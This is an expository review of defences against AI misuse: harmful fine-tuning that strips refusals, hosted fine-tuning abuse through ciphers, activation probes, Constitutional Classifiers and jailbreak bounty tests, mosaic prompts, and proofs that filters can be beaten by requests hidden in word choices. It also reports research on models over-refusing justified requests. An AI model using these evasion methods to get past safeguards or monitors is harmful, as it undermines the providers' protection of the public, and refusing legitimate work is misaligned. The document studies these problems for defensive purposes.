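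All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. That count includes any increase, however small, so it overstates how uniformly weak the defences were. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did without a defence.

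The attacker did not always get a useful model. These are some of the results at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |

When Vaccine was used to defend Llama 2, the attacked model was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, reduced the attacked Zephyr model's general ability, but by much less than the collapse it was meant to cause. VAA, an anchoring defence, did more damage on Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from random guessing among four options.

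VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness that never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before release, and few developers would want to publish a model after such a loss. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether this defence would survive a longer attack than the ones they ran.

The study has other limits. The team ran each setting only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and tested none of the defences that work mainly by removing harmful information, such as RepNoise. All the models were small by current standards. Still, the team used the simplest attack available and did not try to tailor it to any of the defences, as a real attacker could.

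Their results fit a wider pattern described by Casper and colleagues, in which developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have usually broken the best defences within several hundred fine-tuning steps. One reason is that the original tests were narrow. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on two defences in which changing the random seed or the fine-tuning data overturned the published conclusions. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, in an attempt to make such tests comparable.

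Even a defence that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps might not delay an attacker for long, because Casper and colleagues estimate that so many steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attack more expensive. Collecting good training examples may be a greater obstacle than the training itself, but it is unclear how great.

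*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a component, inserted into the model, that detects internal patterns typical of harmful examples and sets the gradient to zero for them. If ∇*L* is zero in the update rule, then *w*′ = *w*, and the layers before the component learn nothing from the example. In six combinations of model and dataset, this kept the success rate of attacks close to its level before fine-tuning. The attacker in these tests was weak, with about a hundred harmful examples and one graphics processor. The defence also depends on the provider being able to protect the component, for example by encrypting it. The tests exclude attackers who delete or replace the component, which anyone who holds ordinary, unprotected weights can do. Because the method keeps a small part of the model out of the user's control, it is closer to an access restriction than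 to a defence for fully open weights.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Moonshot did this with data on cyberattacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes earlier evidence that omitting such material makes a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

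### OpenAI's worst-case test

If attackers may be able to remove a model's refusals after release, its developer needs to know what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers attacked the model using the company's own training methods, which few real attackers could match. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind as someone who was skilled in machine learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

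The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity by training it on material from each field and giving it practice in using tools such as a web browser. They compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

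The biology results show why tests should use the harmfully fine-tuned version of a model rather than the released one. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After harmful fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training in that skill. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

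Fine-tuning gpt-oss made little difference to its performance in cybersecurity. After the model was trained on 264 hacking puzzles, its score on harder puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, which required many steps in sequence, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and extra training in hacking did not fix them.

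OpenAI's internal safety group concluded from this work that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but would not advance the frontier much. They had fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with the Chinese models and overstates how much gpt-oss added.

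Other limitations, by contrast, may have led the study to underestimate the risk. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds, because a series of small increases could eventually reach the High level.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, but it asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. Some of these changed the experiment. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated the models and added training closer to what that test measured. It did not publish clear criteria for the High level. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds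 but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the method but not the threshold that the model reportedly stayed below. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request but reports that its conclusions did not change.

METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For instance, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse. The results also cover only one model and a set of rivals from the summer of 2025, so they provide little evidence about the much stronger open-weight models released since.

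### Tests of later models

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called such tests a necessary step and recommended judging a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They want a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because a provider's other controls can't make up for an error once the weights are public. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages: selected security partners tested it first, an API followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

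Under formal rules DeepSeek adopted on December 3, 2026, approval to offer a model online no longer includes approval to release its weights, ChinaTechNews reports. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading hosted ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight one in a given area can go through standard procedures. If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must take measures against the risk and get approval from its ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading hosted models, DeepSeek may release the weights only if its analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety. The committee's members are from the company's own departments, and outside experts join when necessary, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

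Before any release of weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. This is more realistic than testing the complete service, but neither ChinaTechNews nor Liu mentions any plan to fine-tune the model before testing it. An unfiltered model still has the refusals from its safety training, which can hide what it is able to do. OpenAI's model scored zero on the questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them, until the researchers trained the refusals away.

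## Fine-tuning as a hosted service

An attacker can carry out harmful fine-tuning without a copy of the model's weights if the provider does the training. The attacker needs only an account and a file of examples, and the provider updates the weights. A fine-tuning service is therefore a borderline case for the claim that harmful fine-tuning depends on access to the weights.

OpenAI opened "self-serve" fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, which customers could use without involving its staff. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. That is too many datasets for people to review, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

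### From upload to hosting

A law firm that wants a model to write in its house style starts by uploading pairs of prompts and example answers to the provider. The provider knows which account sent the file, can limit how many training jobs the account runs, and can keep the file as evidence. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights doesn't have to show the training examples to anyone.

The provider then screens the examples, usually with a classifier. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule, which rejects a dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or that is meant to produce a model that would violate them. Rejecting a dataset over a single flagged example would shut out honest customers, such as a company that has to include abusive messages to train a model to recognise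 them.

During training, the provider can add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data, so that each gradient step also reinforces the refusals. The loss then has two parts:

*L*(*w*) = *L*customer(*w*) + μ × *L*refusal(*w*).

The provider chooses μ, the weight given to the added refusals in training. If μ is too low, the refusals have little effect, and if it is too high, the customer may not get the behaviour they paid for. The developer of an open-weight model can only simulate an attack before release, whereas the provider of a service takes part in the actual fine-tuning. The provider can also limit the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

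Before the customer can use the fine-tuned model, the provider can ask it harmful questions and compare its refusals with those of the original. If the model has become less safe, the provider can withhold it. This test can catch accidental damage as well as attacks, but it covers only the questions the tester thinks to ask. A model might refuse a harmful question in plain English but answer the same question in a cipher the customer has taught it.

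If the model passes, the provider hosts it under the same filters and monitoring as its other models, and can delete it if the earlier checks missed something.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Early fine-tuning services were easy to abuse. Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that in 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with about ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20. They also did this to Llama 2, an open-weight model. Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights does not address the real weakness, fine-tuning itself, because any provider that offers fine-tuning has the same problem.

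The attack worked on both kinds of model, but the developer could still correct its mistake only on the hosted one. OpenAI could change its screening for all future customers. According to its list of product retirements, *Deprecations*, it also set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, including those customers had fine-tuned.

If ten harmful examples can be enough to make a model dangerous, the number of them in a dataset is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. Better classifiers can help, but Davies and colleagues showed that, under realistic assumptions, a provider cannot prevent every fine-tuning attack by checking examples or requests one at a time.

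### A monitor inside the model

A provider can also examine the fine-tuned model's activations. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which Anthropic partly funded, proposes this as a defence against customers who hide harmful material in a cipher. The text may look innocent to a filter or a human reviewer, but the model has learned to decode it, so its activations may reveal the hidden meaning.

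The monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. It uses the activations in one layer of the network at the last token of a request. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A provider could block requests that score above one threshold and flag those in a middle band for review. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Like a provider's other filters, it protects only a hosted model.

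To test the probe, the researchers built a benchmark called CIFR and fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on its datasets. Some copies learned ordinary tasks, such as following instructions or predicting what a protein does. Seven others learned to answer harmful questions, each in a different cipher. The researchers trained the probe on activations from several of the ordinary models and four of the cipher models. The other three ciphers were not in the probe's training data, and one of them came from a different family than the four that were.

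The researchers compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate Claude model told to watch for hidden messages, and the fine-tuned model itself, asked to judge whether a request was harmful. An attacker can choose the cipher, so the worst result matters more than the average. These are the lowest accuracies for each monitor:

| Monitor | Ordinary fine-tuned models | Ciphers used to train the probe | Ciphers new to the probe |
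|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 65.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model | 83.0% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Probe | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |

The moderation filter missed almost every request in a cipher. The separate Claude model caught every request in five of the seven ciphers but did badly on the two that hid the message in lines of poetry. The fine-tuned model did better on those two, but a provider can't rely on it, because the attacker chose its training data and could have trained it to give false verdicts.

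The paper's main figure for the probe is over 99%, but the figure for the hardest of the new ciphers is 96.8%. At that rate, about three in every hundred harmful requests would go undetected, although the other 97 would give the provider good reason to close the account.

It is less clear what the probe detects. The cipher tests contained only harmful requests, so a monitor that flagged everything written in a cipher would have scored 100%. When the researchers trained the probe on plain text alone, it did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but it did much better once they added a single family of ciphers to the training data. They take this as a sign that the probe learns to recognise harm regardless of the cipher, but it may partly have learned to recognise ciphers. That would matter little to most honest customers, who have no reason to use a cipher.

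In another experiment, the researchers removed the pattern that the probe had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first hundred or so probes worked almost equally well. So signs of harm are spread widely through the activations, which may make them difficult for an attacker to erase. The researchers also warn that, for the same reason, any single probe might miss harm that shows up in a different pattern.

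The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to defeat it. Such attackers could use their examples to try this, because the examples shape the activations that the probe reads. The researchers also left for later work whether the probe can detect attacks like those of Davies and colleagues. The problem is likely to grow as models improve. The researchers dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the model could not write harmful answers in them, but they expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers.

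### OpenAI withdraws the right

A provider can avoid the whole problem by not letting customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform in three stages, which OpenAI lists as follows:

- From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start training jobs.
- From July 2, 2026, neither could organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
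- From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

OpenAI has since brought the last date forward to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which may be soon after training. By May 2026, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* could find only versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Digital Matters lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last possible day might have it for only a month.

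OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, but it told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions better, prompts are now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and fewer customers need it (quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers, 2026). The first stage of the closure made an attack harder to start, because a new account has not been enough since May. An attacker would need control of an organisation's account that already had a history of fine-tuning.

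Other companies continued to offer hosted fine-tuning after OpenAI's decision. In May 2026, according to Sawers, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft had extended fine-tuning for two OpenAI models in February 2026. Its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) stated that existing customers could continue to train these models on Microsoft Foundry, its cloud platform for AI, and that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of them. A developer that wants to stop hosted fine-tuning of its own model therefore also has to consider which cloud companies can train it.

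### Where the customers go

Withdrawing customers' right to fine-tune a hosted model protects it more reliably than screening their training examples, because the provider no longer has to work out which examples are dangerous. The downside depends on what those customers do instead.

Many customers will probably switch from fine-tuning to writing better prompts. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI, who thinks most developers already rely on prompts, while a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever. The provider still supervises customers who switch to prompts.

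Some customers cannot replace fine-tuning with prompts. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters wrote that prompts and retrieved documents could not give a character a consistent personality. Such a customer could move to another hosted service or fine-tune an open-weight model, which no provider would monitor.

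Gomes warns that restrictions without supervised alternatives cause this kind of displacement, pushing activity from places that outsiders can partly audit to places with very little oversight. The evidence is indirect. For example, Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that people get around bans when they want a tool badly enough, but the survey did not measure how many fine-tuning customers would switch to open-weight models.

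Closing a hosted fine-tuning service may take little from an attacker, who could already remove the refusals from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it in private. The attacker loses only what the hosted model could do better. If that includes serious help with a biological weapon, the closure could be worth a great deal of inconvenience to honest customers. The closure does little to stop the attacker if an open-weight model is just as capable, and a law firm that moves to that model has to check for itself whether training on its letters has weakened the refusals.

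## Prompt restrictions: what can be judged from a request

When customers use prompts instead of fine-tuning, the provider can examine every request and answer. Examining them limits misuse only as far as the provider can tell from the text what a person is trying to do. A request for ransomware and a ransom note leaves little doubt, but many requests about computer security or biology are ambiguous.

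### Rules, refusals, filters and fixed tasks

Providers usually begin with written usage rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals who want the company to relax its safeguards, lists activities that Anthropic forbids even to customers with the widest permissions. These activities include extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, and making any request that states a malicious purpose. The last rule will mostly catch careless people, since an attacker can leave the purpose out. Written rules give the provider grounds for removing customers who break them, but they don't block requests by themselves.

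Safety training builds some of these rules into the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. Trained refusals need no extra software, but models often apply them too broadly. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Apart from a control group, each request came with a good reason for breaking the rule, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families, an illegitimate government that censors a journalist, or an urgent situation that justifies an exception to a fair rule. The 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of the requests outside the control group, even when helping would have posed no separate danger. The models discussed the reason in 57.5% of cases but often declined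 to help anyway. People can disagree about when breaking a rule is justified, although the researchers tried to keep only cases where the injustice was obvious.

A classifier is easier to adjust because the provider can change it without retraining the main model. It scores each request or answer, and the provider blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmful requests but also more of the legitimate ones.

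The provider can also send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. When OpenAI's classifiers flag suspicious cybersecurity work on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sends the traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. A programmer flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets less help than the stronger model would have given. OpenAI shows in its request logs which model answered, so that customers can report mistakes. Without this information, a customer might conclude that the model had become worse.

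The tightest restriction is to offer only a product that performs a fixed task. In what Anthropic calls a "constrained product", customers use a tool that another company has built for defensive security work, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. The tool might have a single button that checks a company's code for known flaws. Anthropic accepts applications for such products from companies it has already approved. It doesn't yet allow those companies to let their customers write prompts to a model with relaxed safeguards.

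*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme version in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance, so the model works like an enormous lookup table. Of the filters the paper considers, this is the only kind whose results a provider could fully verify. But checking all the combinations could require unreasonable resources, and the model would lose most of its usefulness.

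### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 2% of its blocks are correct.

The general formula for the share of correct blocks is

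*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*b*),

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *b* is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. In the example, *h* is 0.0001, *c* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.005.

Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, only about 2% of its blocks would still be correct (100 of 5,100). Reducing the false blocks to a tenth would raise that share to about 16%. The share also depends on whose requests the classifier screens. If 1% of the requests were harmful, as they might be among accounts that the provider already suspects, about two thirds of the original classifier's blocks would be correct.

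A provider that closed an account after a single block would therefore lose about 50 honest customers for every attacker. Waiting for a second or third block helps less than one might expect, because some honest customers are wrongly blocked more often than others. A chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day, for example, may trigger the classifier repeatedly.

The five harmful requests that get through also matter because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier's average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated attempts. Developers also test their classifiers by paying people to break them.

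### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a set of filters that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and a universal one works on most of the harmful questions in a field. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would still be far from having one after getting a single answer by luck. The novice would need help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

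The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreaking techniques. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

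The allowed categories also helped the classifiers catch harmful requests. When the team left them out of the training data, the classifiers became much less robust at the same level of false blocks. A classifier trained on many harmless chemistry examples can distinguish them more precisely from dangerous ones.

One classifier checks the request, and a second checks the answer as the main model generates it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer mid-sentence if the estimate passes a threshold. A user might already have read something useful by then, but this happened in only 1.17% of attempts in the team's tests.

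Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through the security company HackerOne, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate they spent about 4,700 hours on it, though the figure could be as low as 3,200. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all attempts.

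One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The cause was a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the team built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They ran automated tests on it using attacks that were not in its training data. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

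The system that people tested for thousands of hours is therefore not the one with the low rate of false blocks. When the team applied its improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, false blocks fell to about 1.74%. The improved method also resisted a sample of the participants' attacks better than the prototype had, but the participants had not designed those attacks to defeat it.

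The rate of wrongful blocking also varies widely between customers, which the average does not show. The practical version wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by experts. A school pupil would rarely be blocked, while a research chemist might be blocked several times a day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some were due to the classifier not understanding the chemistry well enough.

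### Reading the question with the answer

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless document and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the request, which the classifier checking the answers did not see.

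The team replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team then added a cheaper classifier that checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier for a decision. The cheaper classifier couldn't refuse anything on its own, so the team could let it flag more exchanges than necessary.

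The final version uses a linear probe for the first check, as in the defence against ciphers in fine-tuned models, because a probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe is suspicious, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

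final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination did better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The team paid people to attack each version and counted a flaw as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Serious flaws per 100,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
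|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. The improvement in security is less certain because it is based on very few serious flaws. Testers found one in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, and would have found about four at the older design's rate. The comparison is also less reliable because the versions protected different models and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests.

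Comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs probably overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the later team rebuilt it. Both intermediate versions also refused less than the final one. The final figure comes from a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts all refusals, including correct ones. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers may again have more harmless requests blocked than other customers.

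No tester found a universal jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. Testers also found none for the version with a low-compute classifier in front, but experts outside the reward programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A failed search by paid testers is therefore limited evidence about what a well-funded group could do.

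### The same words from two people

A better classifier can misread fewer requests, but sometimes a request's meaning is clear and the provider still can't tell whether to answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher needs to know this to choose a vaccine target, but an attacker could use the same facts to alter a virus so that the immune system no longer recognises it.

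When researchers and attackers ask the same question, the provider makes a false block if it refuses a researcher and a false pass if it answers an attacker. It can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user wrote that too, and an attacker can also claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul treats this as a separate problem from jailbreaks, because even a filter that nobody could trick would lack the information to tell the two groups apart. He therefore proposes refusing such questions by default and answering them for verified users.

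Cybersecurity has the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI acknowledges that penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), analysing malware and searching for software flaws use knowledge that could also enable attacks. Anthropic warns that even security professionals it has approved may face refusals and blocks on work their permissions allow.

Attacks on widely used cryptography joined the list in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also began strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models used only by their own staff, so that the models would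 not help anyone develop new attacks of this kind.

This line will be hard to draw from the content of requests. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that cryptographers establish that a system is safe by trying to break it, so a defender's request may look exactly like an attacker's. A few months before the companies' joint statement, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented such work as research. It described how the company's staff used a Claude model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. An outside researcher continuing that work would be asking for the kind of help that the companies now intend to prevent. The joint statement does not specify whether the new safeguards are refusals, classifiers or something else, or whether there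 will be exceptions for cryptographers.

### Dividing a harmful task

An attacker can also avoid asking the harmful question. Wybitul gives the example of asking how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, which any filter should refuse. The attacker could instead ask several questions that might each look ordinary, such as the one about surface proteins, and get much of the same information from the combined answers.

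Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt and describe it with a simple formula. A harmful text *w* consists of parts *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that determines how they fit together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ).

An attacker can ask for each part of a harmful output in a separate conversation and put the parts together without the model's help. In one example, a polite company email and two short pieces of code, all with ordinary uses, become a tool for spying on what someone types. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the complete tool. Isaac Asimov used the same idea in a novel where robots that may not harm people each perform an innocent step of a poisoning.

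This method requires the attacker to know *S*. In the extreme case, a model that will write single letters of the alphabet gives an attacker every part of every harmful text, but the letters are useful only to someone who already knows the text. Similarly, a person who can break the development of a weapon into the right innocent questions, and recognise wrong answers, already knows a good deal about weapons. An anonymous amateur would find this much harder than a well-funded group with trained staff. The amateur could also ask the model for the structure, but a filter might recognise that request more easily.

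### What no filter can guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. One argument, by Glukhov and colleagues, relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't identify all malware by examining code. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. But antivirus companies have never found a general method for real programs, and malware writers work hard to mislead the methods that exist.

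Glukhov and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on unlimited memory. Suppose that a filter checks only the model's answers, and that it must block a coded version of any forbidden text if the user knows the code. A harmless answer, such as a poem about autumn, could stand for instructions for tax fraud in a code shared by the user and the model. The filter can't determine which codes the user knows, so it must block the poem. The same applies to every other answer, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

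This proof assumes that the model can correctly apply any code that a user describes to it, and that the filter has no access to the request describing the code. An exchange classifier does have access to that request, and a probe reads the model's activations, which the proof also leaves out. Glukhov and colleagues accept both limits, though they expect that filters with more information would still have trouble with programs and mosaic prompts. Their result is best read as an argument against filtering answers alone, which Anthropic's team later found to be weak in practice.

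Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion about filters that read requests. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder when *r*, raised to the power 2^*t*, is divided by *n*. Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. The only known method for someone without the primes is to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and using more computers does not speed this up. Take *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Ten squarings give the answer 16. The puzzle's author, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, can take a shortcut. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The answer is therefore 2^4, or 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large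 *t*, the difference between the two methods becomes enormous.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as an ordinary message by generating text with a language model and letting the encrypted data, which looks random, replace the model's usual random choices between possible next words. The model that receives the message recovers the data from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't detect that there is one.

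The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The filter is much faster than the model.
- The model has been built to look for hidden requests and carry them out.

The assumption about speed is realistic, because a provider wants its filter to use far less computation than the model. The assumption about the model is weaker. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, and the theorem proves only that some models cannot be protected in this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016, for instance, a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. A provider that trains its own model and keeps others from changing it has some protection against this attack. A customer who fine-tunes a model to teach it a secret cipher comes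 closer to what the proof describes.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that read answers, including filters more powerful than the model, but it applies only when the harm itself is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain groups of clients. The result is less relevant to a request for malware or a toxin, where an expert can usually see what an answer is for.

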